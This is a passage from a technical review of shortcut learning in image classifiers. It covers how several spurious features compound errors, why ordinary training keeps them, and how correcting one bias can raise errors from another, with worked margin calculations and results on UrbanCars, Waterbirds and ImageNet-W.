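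When Alavi used the average drop for each shortcut instead of the drop for each image, R² was still 0.971, but the largest error rose to 69.8 points. Predictions from averages can therefore be good overall but badly wrong for a particular group. The predictions for MultiCelebA and UrbanCars rely on even coarser averages.

The experiment also shows that testing one conflict at a time can miss large errors. With ordinary training, accuracy mostly stayed at 93% or higher when one shortcut conflicted, because the other three outweighed it. Accuracy on the worst group was 0%, although in-distribution accuracy was 99.2%. This is plausible given the average drops in margin, which were about 7.5 for the patch, 7.4 for the border, and 3.6 each for the tint and the stripes. Because the networks made practically no use of the animal, the margin with everything aligned was roughly half the total of these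 drops, or 11. Flipping the patch leaves a margin of 3.5, and flipping the border as well leaves −3.9. In a version with eight shortcuts, randomizing any one of them changed at most 1.3% of the answers, but accuracy was again 0% when all eight conflicted.

### Limits of the rule

The rule assumes that the shortcuts are independent within each class, which is true by design in all the tests above but often false in natural data. If two shortcuts are each 95% reliable and always agree, such as two visible signs of the same property, the second adds no information, so their combined salience is 2.94 and not 5.89. A core feature with a salience of 3.89 would outweigh them, and an ideally trained model would get the CC cell right. That cell would also contain 5% of the training examples instead of 0.25%. In CelebA, gender and makeup are strongly correlated, though they do not always agree.

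Even a milder dependence can matter a lot, as one of Alavi's simulations shows. Half of the training examples had some of their shortcuts replaced by random values. A conflict on one of these shortcuts then suggested that the example came from the altered half, where the others were unreliable too. Applying the rule with each shortcut's correct average reliability gave the wrong outcome for 4.0% of groups, about ten times the error rate for independent shortcuts. An exact calculation that accounted for the dependence was wrong for 0.6%.

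The theorem also covers only inputs whose core feature points to the correct class. If the core feature is sometimes misleading, aligned shortcuts correct some of its errors. In the example with reliabilities of 98% and 95%, the two aligned shortcuts override a misleading core feature, so accuracy with no conflict is 100%. With one conflict, the shortcuts cancel each other out and accuracy falls to 98%, and with two conflicts it is 0%. A drop under a single conflict can therefore come from pictures that the model got right only because of the shortcuts. This matters a great deal for the cats and dogs, because networks that could rely only on the animal were about 73% accurate.

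Unequal class sizes also shift the margins, because the model adds a constant in favour of the more common class, equal to the log-odds of that class. In MultiCelebA the constant would be about 1.0 in favour of high cheekbones, which may be why the model seems to recognise them better than low ones.

Finally, a deep network can do more than add up clues. It could learn, for example, to give more weight to the core feature when two shortcuts disagree, and the additive rule cannot describe such an interaction. The errors of up to 16 points in the four-shortcut test suggest that some such interactions exist. Buecheler and colleagues looked for interactions in a very different system, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, by testing all eight combinations of three promotional cues. They found no significant interaction on the log-odds scale, but their data do not rule out moderate ones.

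### When more spurious features help

Although errors from several biases can compound, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that using more shortcuts can help a model on data that differ from the training set. They started from a surprising observation about averaging a network's weights from before and after training on a specific task. The averaged network correctly classified many images that both original versions got wrong.

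One explanation uses a task with three classes: camels, cows and dogs. In the training pictures, camels stand on sand and have brown fur, cows stand on grass and have dotted fur, and dogs are indoors and have black fur. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, while another uses shape and fur. Both models then classify a picture of a brown dog on grass.

| | Dog | Cow | Camel | Answer |
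|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | cow |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | camel |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | dog |

When two spurious features in an image of a dog favour different wrong classes, averaging them halves the influence of each, while the evidence from the dog's shape stays the same. In a task with two classes, all spurious features that conflict with the label favour the same wrong class. For example, if a classifier that labels cheekbones "high" or "low" associates both old age and being male with "low", both attributes favour the wrong class for an old man with high cheekbones.

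When there are more classes, spurious features that point to a wrong class are less likely to point to the same one. Lin and colleagues assume that each spurious feature fails with probability p in the new data and then takes a value typical of a randomly chosen class, which may be the correct one. Under this assumption, two features that both point to a wrong class will point to the same one half the time with three classes and one time in nine with ten. The large error on Multi-Color MNIST, which has ten classes, shows that errors can still compound with that many.

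Spurious features can also help in a task with two classes if they are rarely wrong about the same people. For example, a model with no usable core feature might follow the majority of several equally strong shortcuts, each of which is wrong for 20% of people.

| Shortcuts | Accuracy if they fail independently | People for whom all fail | Accuracy on those people | Accuracy if they always fail together |
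|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20% | 0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.8% | 0% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.03% | 0% | 80.0% |

More shortcuts raise average accuracy because a shortcut usually fails alone and the others outweigh it. The fully conflicting group becomes smaller, but the model still misclassifies every example in it. Lin and colleagues study average accuracy on new data, whereas worst-group accuracy measures accuracy on that group however small it is, so their result is consistent with the additive rule. They note that a combination of ERM models may still depend heavily on spurious features and fail in the worst case.

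The benefit disappears if a single change in circumstances makes all the shortcuts fail for the same people, as the last column shows. It also shrinks when one shortcut is much stronger than the rest, because the others can no longer outweigh it. Lin and colleagues observed a similar problem when they averaged networks. The version trained on the specific task was overconfident on unfamiliar images, so its mistakes dominated the average. Reducing this overconfidence during training raised the averaged network's accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points across five altered versions of ImageNet.

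## Why ordinary training keeps several shortcuts

The training data usually include a few people whose spurious attributes all conflict with the label, but they mostly don't lead training to weaken the shortcuts. Although each of them raises the average loss, they are rare, and a large network can fit them without giving up the shortcuts. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, also tends towards solutions that use shortcuts, even when the core feature alone would predict every training label.

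### How little the exceptions add to the loss

If k biases are independent and each is aligned in a share ρ of the examples, the fully conflicting group makes up (1 − ρ)^k of the data. For 10,000 images with ρ = 0.95, the table compares two ways of lowering the average loss. The first raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 100% on every fully conflicting image, which lowers the loss by −log 0.1 = 2.3 per image. The second raises it from 98% to 99% on the fully aligned images.

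| Biases | Fully conflicting images | Gain from correcting them | Gain from more confidence on aligned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.115 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.0058 | 0.0092 |
| 3 | about 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0087 |

Correcting the exceptions is worth twelve times as much as the extra confidence when there is one bias, but about a thirtieth as much when there are three.

With a second bias, 500 images still conflict with the first, but only 25 of them also conflict with the second. In the other 475, the second attribute points to the right class, so the model can often classify them correctly without weakening either shortcut.

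Testing on fresh data that resemble the training set does not expose the problem either. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a regression model, a trade-off between avoiding a spurious correlation and achieving a low test loss, so relying on the correlation can improve performance on such data.

The exceptions gain influence late in training. With the usual log loss, an example pulls on the model's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. An exception at p = 0.1 pulls with a strength of 0.9, and an aligned image at p = 0.99 with a strength of only 0.01. But 25 such exceptions match the combined pull of the 9,025 fully aligned images only when the aligned images reach about p = 0.9975. By then, a large network may have another way to reduce the loss on the exceptions.

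### Memorising the exceptions

A network can also fit rare examples by memorising them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks of different widths on the blond-hair task, weighting the loss so that each group counted equally in total. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and 25.6% of its worst test group. The widest networks made no training errors, but their error on the worst test group exceeded 60%. The rare groups' small share of the average loss cannot explain this, because the weighting had given every group an equal share.

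Their explanation compares how many examples a model has to memorise under each strategy. As in the artificial problem of Idrissi and colleagues, their inputs have a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise features. With enough noise features, the noise of any two examples is nearly unrelated, so the model can correct one training example by adding weight along that example's noise, with hardly any effect on the others. Each correction makes the weights larger, and long training tends towards the smallest weights that fit every example. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the exceptions, whereas one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all the examples, which can be far more.

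The same reasoning suggests why training keeps several shortcuts. Suppose the core feature predicts the label correctly for 90% of 10,000 images, two shortcuts each do so for 95%, and all three are independent within each class.

| Rule | Images left to memorise |
|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 1,000 |
| One shortcut alone | 500 |
| Majority of the core feature and both shortcuts | 120 |

The majority rule fails on the 25 images where both shortcuts are wrong, and on 95 images where the core feature and one shortcut are wrong. It needs the least memorisation, but it misclassifies every new person in the fully conflicting group.

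Two further experiments support the explanation. In simulations with equally large groups, wider models no longer did worse on the worst group. And when Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues discarded images from the blond-hair training set until all groups were the same size, a wide network's worst-group error was only 15.1%, although 3.4% of the images remained. With fewer aligned images, a model that uses the core feature has fewer examples to memorise. Balancing groups this way is much harder with several biases. The smallest of MultiCelebA's eight groups has 40 images, so balancing them would leave 320 of the dataset's 66,952 images.

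Memorisation cannot be the only reason ERM keeps shortcuts on MultiCelebA, because the model there had not fully fitted the exceptions. The argument also depends on the core feature being noisy, so it would not explain shortcuts in a task where the core feature always predicts the correct label.

### Shortcuts despite a perfect core feature

Two papers study that case with linear models. An example's margin is again its score in favour of the correct class. When a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly, long training with the log loss leads towards the *max-margin* solution. This solution has the smallest *norm* (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all those that give every example a margin of at least 1.

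Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, begin with a case where this works well. The core feature is exactly +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the shortcut usually agrees with it. The max-margin solution ignores the shortcut completely, however strong the correlation. Real data differ in a way that changes the result:

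1. A core feature such as the shape of a handwritten digit consists of many numbers, and some examples are harder to separate than others. The more examples there are, the larger the norm needed to separate them all by shape.
2. The exceptions to the shortcut are few, so separating only them by shape takes a much smaller norm.
3. A model can therefore use the shortcut for the aligned majority and the core feature mainly for the exceptions. The combined norm is smaller, so this is the max-margin solution.

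Let r be the norm needed to separate the exceptions divided by the norm needed to separate everything, both using the core feature alone. The weight of a shortcut with values ±1 provably lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8, and a conflict lowers the margin by at least 1.6, enough to turn a margin of 1 negative. If r is 1, the upper limit is zero, so the shortcut gets no positive weight.

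Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that noise can have the same effect even when the core feature is a single number that predicts the label perfectly. Each input had 300 numbers: a core feature equal to the label (±1), a shortcut ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. But it scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. It had fewer weights than training examples, so this failure does not require an oversized model.

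A simplified calculation shows why training favours the shortcut. Suppose there are ten exceptions, and each example's noise has a squared length of 300 and is unrelated to that of the others. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so its squared norm is 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut instead gives every aligned example a margin of 1 and adds only 0.01 to the squared norm. The exceptions then have margins of −1, and raising each to 1 by fitting its noise adds 2²/300, or about 0.13 for all ten. The total squared norm is about 0.14, a seventh of that of the core-only model. The best mixture takes about 0.12 of the margin from the core feature and 0.88 from the shortcut. A new exception, whose noise the model has not memorised, gets a margin of about −0.75.

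If unequal margins are the cause, keeping them equal should help. Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model with fewer weights than examples, and the same margin on every example, can use only the core feature in this task. They tested four losses that discourage large margins on the blond-hair task, without group labels for training or tuning. Worst-group accuracy was between 70.3% and 76.7%, compared with 57.5% for ERM, though these are averages of only two runs. Their account may also explain why tuning helps ERM so much here. A high learning rate with strong weight decay keeps the margins from growing, and their best ERM run had a similar loss on aligned and conflicting examples.

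Shortcuts can also persist because training stops too early. Nagarajan and colleagues studied the simple case where the max-margin solution ignores the shortcut. The first steps of gradient descent still put weight on the shortcut, because it predicts the correct label for most examples. The gradients shrink as the loss falls, so the shortcut's influence relative to the core feature declines only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is training time. Halving that influence requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

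### One cue at the expense of the others

These results explain why shortcuts survive, but two other theories suggest that only one of them should.

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. They trained networks on data with one simple feature and up to 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features had no effect on the networks' ability to separate the classes, while scrambling the simple one reduced it to chance. In another test, the simple feature could predict the label for at most 95% of examples, while the complex ones predicted it for all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature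 and were about 95% accurate.

They found the same with pictures that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a 1 to a truck. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, although a network trained on the vehicles alone was 95.4% accurate. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the top-ranked components of what a network has learned as its most important features, and finds that networks generally do learn the vehicle features too. A network may therefore learn a feature that has no effect on its answers.

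*Gradient starvation* is a possible mechanism for such crowding out. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Once a model gives an image a 99% probability of the correct label because of gender, the image affects the weights with only 1% of the maximum strength, so the model learns little from it about cheekbones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) gives a more precise definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a linearised network with two features that differ in strength and whose learning is coupled.

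They also tried penalising large scores as a remedy, using handwritten digits whose colour was misleading at test time. The penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, where random guessing gives 50%. The models trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4% on pictures with a colour but no digit, so the colour shortcut remained, but the penalty had allowed the model to learn shape as well. With several biases, the same penalty might strengthen a second shortcut along with the core feature.

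The evidence for starvation as the cause is weaker than these numbers suggest. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show gradients diminishing during training. Puli and colleagues found that the penalty also works in their linear task, even though that task violates an assumption of the starvation theory. They attribute the penalty's success to more equal margins.

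### Which cue networks choose when all are equally reliable

Scimeca and colleagues ran their test of equally reliable cues on faces and also on simple drawings of shapes that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. A plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer matched the colour almost 100% of the time and each of the other cues a third of the time, as expected with three classes if the networks use colour alone. A ResNet with 20 layers also relied mostly on colour, but it used size, shape and orientation somewhat, in that order. The ranking hardly changed over ten random starting points.

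Researchers tested whether simpler cues win by measuring how large a network had to be to learn each cue's labels with less than 1% error. Colour required about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Networks preferred the cues in the same order. When the researchers removed colour, size became the preferred cue.

On faces, the networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age, but no cue dominated as colour did. Without ethnicity, they preferred gender. The networks were perfectly accurate on images where all three cues agreed, but no single cue fully accounted for this, so Scimeca and colleagues suspected a further, unlabelled cue. A combination of the three would explain the accuracy equally well. For example, if each cue had two values, a network that followed the majority would be right whenever all three agreed, but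 would match each cue only 75% of the time when they varied independently.

### How several shortcuts survive together

Some networks use one cue and others use several. Alavi's cat-and-dog networks responded to all four artificial shortcuts, and the MultiCelebA model used both gender and age. These results are compatible with simplicity bias if the bias depends on how much the cues differ in difficulty, so that a network can learn several simple cues and still neglect a harder one. Shah and colleagues tested one simple feature against much more complex ones, whereas Alavi's four shortcuts are all simple visual patterns. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* also finds that networks rely on a few coarse patterns in an image and neglect many fine ones that predict the label better.

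When a linear model can use several features directly, the max-margin solution favours using more than one. In Alavi's case, where the features always agree with the label, each feature gets a weight proportional to its size, which keeps the weight norm small. Suppose the core feature has size 1 and two shortcuts each have size 0.9. A margin of 1 requires a squared norm of 1 with the core feature alone, but only 0.38 with all three features. The core feature then contributes 0.38 to the margin and each shortcut contributes 0.31. If one shortcut conflicts with the label, the two shortcuts cancel and the margin falls to 0.38. If both conflict, the margin is −0.24, and the model misclassifies the example even though the core feature contributes more than either shortcut.

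Starvation is also a matter of degree. Under the theorem, a stronger feature reduces the response to a weaker one, but not necessarily to zero. For features of equal strength, Pezeshki and colleagues derive a separate solution, in which the response to each feature depends on how consistently it goes with the label. Two similarly strong shortcuts can therefore both persist.

A result in *MiMu* (2025) fits this weaker kind of competition. The study trained transformers on photographs with the background, a watermark or both as shortcuts, then tested them on images with altered backgrounds. The model trained with both shortcuts did better than the one with only the background and worse than the one with only the watermark. The watermark had apparently taken over some of the background's influence. The test did not isolate images on which both shortcuts conflict, so the result does not contradict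 the claim that errors compound on those images.

On this account, the core feature is the one a network is most likely to leave unlearned, because in many tasks it is harder to learn than any of the shortcuts. Alavi's networks barely used the animal. But no one has established how similar in difficulty two shortcuts must be for a network to learn both. Size was a fairly simple cue in the drawings used by Scimeca and colleagues, yet two of their three network designs relied on colour and not size.

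### What recent work on learning dynamics adds

Several papers from 2026 examine when during training a network learns each feature. The most relevant is *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which includes a bird-classification experiment with two shortcuts. The trained network's answers matched both shortcuts better than they matched the true label. Early in training, however, it learned one shortcut faster than the true label and the other more slowly. This was because it began by labeling every bird a landbird, which happened to fit the first shortcut better. A measure designed to detect shortcuts by how readily the network learns them missed the second one. Early mistakes may therefore not reveal all the biases a model will end up with.

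The other studies mostly consider a single shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a task where the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, a rule that no linear model can express. It proves that a simpler spurious feature competes with the correct rule and inevitably dominates it when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible.

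How much a network relies on a shortcut also depends on how it is trained. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observed that a network learned the colour of handwritten digits first and relied mainly on their shape only later. Smaller batches reduced its reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) changed the order of the training data in a task with four shapes and four textures. A small network trained normally to name the shape was 5.6% accurate when shape and texture conflicted. Another, which first trained on images with random textures, reached 81.2%, with almost the same accuracy on matching images. A cue's reliability early in training can therefore strongly affect how much the network relies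 on it, even if the network later sees the full correlation.

More data may help as well. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as compression, where the description of the data includes both a rule and the examples the rule gets wrong. With few examples, a simple shortcut gives the shorter description. As data accumulate, so do the exceptions, until a more complex rule gives the shorter one. The networks tested in the paper switched features in the predicted order. Several biases could delay this switch considerably, because examples that conflict with all of them accumulate slowly. At ρ = 0.95, collecting 500 such examples takes 10,000 images with one bias, 200,000 with two and 4 million with three.

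## Why suppressing one bias can raise the errors caused by another

When a network relies on several shortcuts at once, weakening one of them can increase its errors on images where another points to the wrong class. Li and colleagues call this the Whac-A-Mole dilemma. The network may compensate by relying more heavily on the remaining shortcut, but errors can increase even if it doesn't. A shortcut that points to the correct class often cancels the effect of one that points to the wrong class, and training that removes the first also removes this protection.

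### Cars with two misleading clues

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study the problem under controlled conditions. Its urban cars include sedans and hatchbacks, and its country cars include pickup trucks and vans. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, such as an alley or a forest road, with another object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of the training images, independently of each other within each class. Of the 8,000 training images, 380 have only a mismatched background, 380 have only a mismatched object, and 20 have both. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

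A ResNet-50 trained with ERM had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%. Its accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when only the background conflicted, 11.2 points lower when only the object did, and 69.2 points lower when both did. Li and colleagues call these differences gaps, and they say a method amplifies a shortcut if it makes that shortcut's gap larger than it is under ERM.

### Correcting for only one bias

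In practice, people often have labels for one bias and don't know about another. To imitate this, Li and colleagues gave four training methods the labels for either the background or the object, and used the same labels to decide when to stop training. The methods work as follows:

- *GroupDRO* gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss.
- *Domain-independent training* uses a separate output layer for each value of the bias.
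- *Subsampling* discards images until all groups are the same size.
- *Last-layer retraining* keeps the network that ERM produced and retrains only its final layer on balanced data.

The table gives the accuracy in each conflicting cell, calculated from the published gaps.

| Labels available | Method | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | ERM | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
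| | GroupDRO | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| | Domain-independent | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| | Subsampling | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| | Last-layer retraining | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Object | ERM | 82.2% | 86.6% | 28.8% |
| | GroupDRO | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| | Domain-independent | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% |
| | Subsampling | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| | Last-layer retraining | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |

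When given labels for only one bias, every method improved accuracy on images that conflicted only with that bias but reduced it on images that conflicted only with the other. GroupDRO with background labels widened the object gap from 11.3 to 26.9 points, and subsampling with object labels widened the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points. When given labels for both biases, every method narrowed all three gaps.

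Accuracy on images with both conflicts rose in all eight cases, though only slightly for subsampling with object labels. ERM did worst on these images, so correcting for even one bias reduced the largest error rate, but it also increased errors on images that ERM had mostly classified correctly.

### Why inferring the labels does not solve the problem

Some methods try to use an ordinary network's mistakes early in training in place of bias labels. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains one network briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. *Environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL) uses a briefly trained network to divide the data into groups, then applies GroupDRO. The results depend heavily on how many epochs, or passes through the training data, the first network completes.

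| Method | Epochs for the first network | Background gap | Object gap | Gap with both conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT | 1 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT | 2 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL | 1 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

(All gaps are in percentage points.)

To find out why, Li and colleagues compared an ERM network's answers with the background, the object and the car type on balanced validation images. After one epoch, the answers matched the background 82.6% of the time, the object 60.6% and the car type only 55.2%. The network's mistakes at that point are mostly on images with unusual backgrounds, so a method that corrects them mainly suppresses reliance on the background. After two epochs, the answers matched the background and the object roughly 71% of the time each, and the mistakes depended more on the object than before.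 This equal reliance doesn't fully explain why the second network in JTT and EIIL then suppressed the object bias instead of both biases equally.

Training JTT's first network for much longer, 40 to 60 epochs, didn't help. The gaps were close to ERM's, presumably because the first network made few mistakes on its training images by then. Li and colleagues also extended *Learning from Failure*, which trains one network to rely on the bias and uses it to correct another. They added a second biased network, hoping each would pick up a different shortcut, but all three gaps were slightly wider than with ERM.

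### A watermark in ImageNet

ImageNet is a natural example of a dataset with multiple shortcuts. Many training photographs in its "carton" class have a Chinese watermark with the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the carton images in the validation set do. Li and colleagues added a similar transparent watermark to every validation image to create a test called ImageNet-W. A ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Accuracy on cartons also rose by 12 to 16 points for CLIP models that had no further training on ImageNet. Some of these models were pretrained on a large collection of web images in which cartons also appear with watermarks.

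The improvement on cartons is the clearest evidence of a shortcut, because writing across a picture should not make its contents easier to recognise. The drop in overall accuracy is harder to interpret. The average probability that the ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so the watermark probably disrupted many images in other ways. The size of the drop also depended heavily on the characters used. The benchmark uses the text that lowered accuracy the most, and six others lowered it by between 2.7 and 12.3 points.

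ImageNet-trained networks also rely on texture and background, so Li and colleagues tested whether reducing one of these shortcuts strengthened the others. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures, which cut the accuracy drop on such images from 69.4 to 64.0 points. However, the accuracy gained by adding a watermark to images of cartons, a measure of reliance on the watermark, rose from 30 to 36 points. Training with altered backgrounds had the same effect on cartons. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three images. Across all 1,000 classes, the accuracy lost to the watermark changed from 25.4 points to 25.9 with altered textures and 25.0 with altered backgrounds.

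Models with different pretraining differ more. One model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images lost 19.8 points on drawings and other artistic versions of objects, while an ImageNet-trained model of the same design lost 50.4. But the Instagram model lost more when backgrounds changed, 10.4 points compared with 5.4. The two models differ in much more than their reliance on texture, so this comparison cannot show that reducing one shortcut strengthened another. The ImageNet results are good evidence that networks trained on natural images use several shortcuts, but much weaker evidence of a Whac-A-Mole effect than the UrbanCars results.

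### Heavier reliance and lost support

The word "amplify" can describe two changes. In *heavier reliance*, training increases the weight of the remaining shortcut, so a conflict on it pushes the score further towards the wrong class. In *loss of support*, the weight of that shortcut stays the same, but the network loses an aligned shortcut that had outweighed it. Alavi shows how loss of support follows from the additive rule for margins.

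Suppose the car itself has a salience of 2.0 (a reliability of 88%), and the background and the object each have a salience of 2.94 (95%). When only the object conflicts, the margin is 2.0 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.0, so the network classifies the image correctly. If training then removes the background's influence but leaves the object's salience at 2.94, the margin becomes 2.0 − 2.94 = −0.94, and the network gets the image wrong.

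| Conflict | Both shortcuts in use | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +7.88 | +4.94 | +2.00 |
| Only background | +2.00 | +4.94 | +2.00 |
| Only object | +2.00 | −0.94 | +2.00 |
| Both | −3.88 | −0.94 | +2.00 |

The network had relied on the object all along, but the background had kept that reliance from causing errors. Someone who measured only the object gap would see accuracy fall from 100% to 0% and might conclude that the network had just started to rely on the object.

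In general, removing an aligned shortcut makes the network misclassify a group if the group's margin was positive but no larger than that shortcut's salience. With two equally strong shortcuts, this happens when the core feature is no stronger than either one. A core feature with a salience of 3.89 would still outweigh a conflicting object by a margin of 0.95 without help from the background.

### What happens to the worst group

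The lowest margin in the table rises at each step, from −3.88 to −0.94 to 2.00. Alavi proves that it always does in the simplified model. A shortcut is *covered* if edits to the training images vary it at random, so that it no longer predicts the label. The worst group is the one that conflicts with every uncovered shortcut, and its margin is the core feature's salience minus the sum of theirs. Covering another shortcut removes a term from that sum and so raises the margin. Worst-group accuracy therefore cannot fall as coverage increases, although accuracy can fall in individual groups. The network classifies every group correctly once the core feature's salience exceeds the sum, so covering every shortcut may be unnecessary.

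In logistic regression simulations where the edits covered every training example, the theory correctly predicted the direction of change, or lack of change, in 99.4% of 19,200 comparisons. When the edits covered only half of the examples, the shortcuts they targeted kept some influence, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. A partial correction can avoid some of the harm to other groups, but it leaves more of the original bias.

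Alavi also tested the prediction on the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, a variant of the standard Waterbirds dataset. The background, water or land, matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images, and the presence or absence of a watermark matched it in 90%. To cover a shortcut, Alavi chose the background, or whether to add the watermark, at random for every training image. The table shows accuracies averaged over five training runs of a ResNet-50.

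| Shortcut covered | No conflict | Only background conflicts | Only watermark conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.3% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Watermark | 99.2% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Covering the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points when only the watermark conflicted, and covering the watermark lowered it by 5.7 points when only the background conflicted. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with neither covered, 85.8% with only the watermark covered, 93.4% with only the background covered, and 98.2% with both covered.

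These losses are small compared with those on UrbanCars, probably because the bird is a strong clue. They were much larger in a version of the cat-and-dog test with eight artificial shortcuts, where the networks barely used the animal. Covering four of the shortcuts reduced average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on the groups where the only conflicting shortcuts were among the other four.

### Results that seem to contradict the rule

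On UrbanCars, training with CutMix reduced accuracy on the worst group, the fully conflicting images, to 10.1%, compared with 28.4% for ERM. CutMix replaces a rectangle in one training image with part of another and mixes their labels in proportion to the areas. Its gaps were 45.0 points for the background, 4.8 for the object and 86.5 for both.

This does not contradict the theorem, because CutMix does not cover either shortcut. The pasted rectangle brings its share of the label, so backgrounds and objects still predict the car type. Loss of support cannot explain the result, because when both shortcuts conflict with the car type, neither supports the correct answer, and weakening one should help. CutMix must have strengthened a shortcut or weakened the network's use of the car itself.

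The published accuracies suggest that CutMix increased the network's reliance on the background. Among images with a conflicting object, a conflicting background lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 2.8 with ERM and 4.6 with CutMix. Among images with a conflicting background, the effect of a conflicting object hardly changed, from 2.5 to 2.3. These estimates are rough because they assume that margins have a similar spread in each cell. If they are about right, the narrower object gap is also misleading, because the network relied on the object nearly as much as with ERM, but an aligned background outweighed it more often.

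Alavi reports a failed prediction from the cat-and-dog experiment with four artificial shortcuts. If a group conflicts only with shortcuts that are already covered, all the remaining ones favour the correct answer, so covering one more should make no difference. But accuracy in such groups fell by 8.5 points on average. Most of the decline came from covering the last shortcut, which lowered accuracy by 24.5 points on average, compared with 1.8 points for the earlier steps.

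The prediction was based on the assumption that the animal always indicates the correct class, but the networks could not recognise many of the animals and had relied on aligned shortcuts to classify them correctly. This is also a loss of support, but here the shortcuts had been compensating for an unclear core feature rather than for another, conflicting shortcut. Removing every shortcut can therefore lower in-distribution accuracy, which fell here from 99.2% to 73.0%, although worst-group accuracy rose from 0.0% to 70.9%.

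The results of the same experiment were more consistent with the claim about the worst group. Of 32 steps that each covered one more shortcut, two significantly lowered worst-group accuracy. Both drops were less than one percentage point, from a starting accuracy below 3%. The worst group's average margin increased in every step.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

Accuracy is only indirect evidence. If a method removes only the object's influence on UrbanCars, each image's margin should end up halfway between its values with an aligned and a conflicting object. Taking the same midpoint between the log-odds of ERM's accuracies predicts 58% accuracy when the background conflicts. If the method instead removes only the background's influence, the same calculation predicts 62% accuracy when the object conflicts.

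Domain-independent training reached 58.1% and 67.7%, so loss of support is enough to explain its wider gaps. Subsampling reached 32.9% and 56.2%, and the first figure is far below the prediction. Balancing the data by object leaves only 800 of the 8,000 training images, about 40 of them with a conflicting background. The network may therefore have relied more on the background, or it may have learned less about cars.

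A direct test is to swap only the object in an image and measure how much the network's margin changes, both before and after suppressing the background. If the object's effect grows relative to that of swapping the car, the network relies on the object more. If errors increase while the object's relative effect stays the same or shrinks, loss of support is the better explanation. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use a similar measure, the drop in the predicted class's score when a clue is removed from the image. They use it on UrbanCars to select clues that affect the answer, then trace their influence through the network's layers.

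Alavi measured how much the watermark changed the margin in the bird experiment, before and after covering the background.

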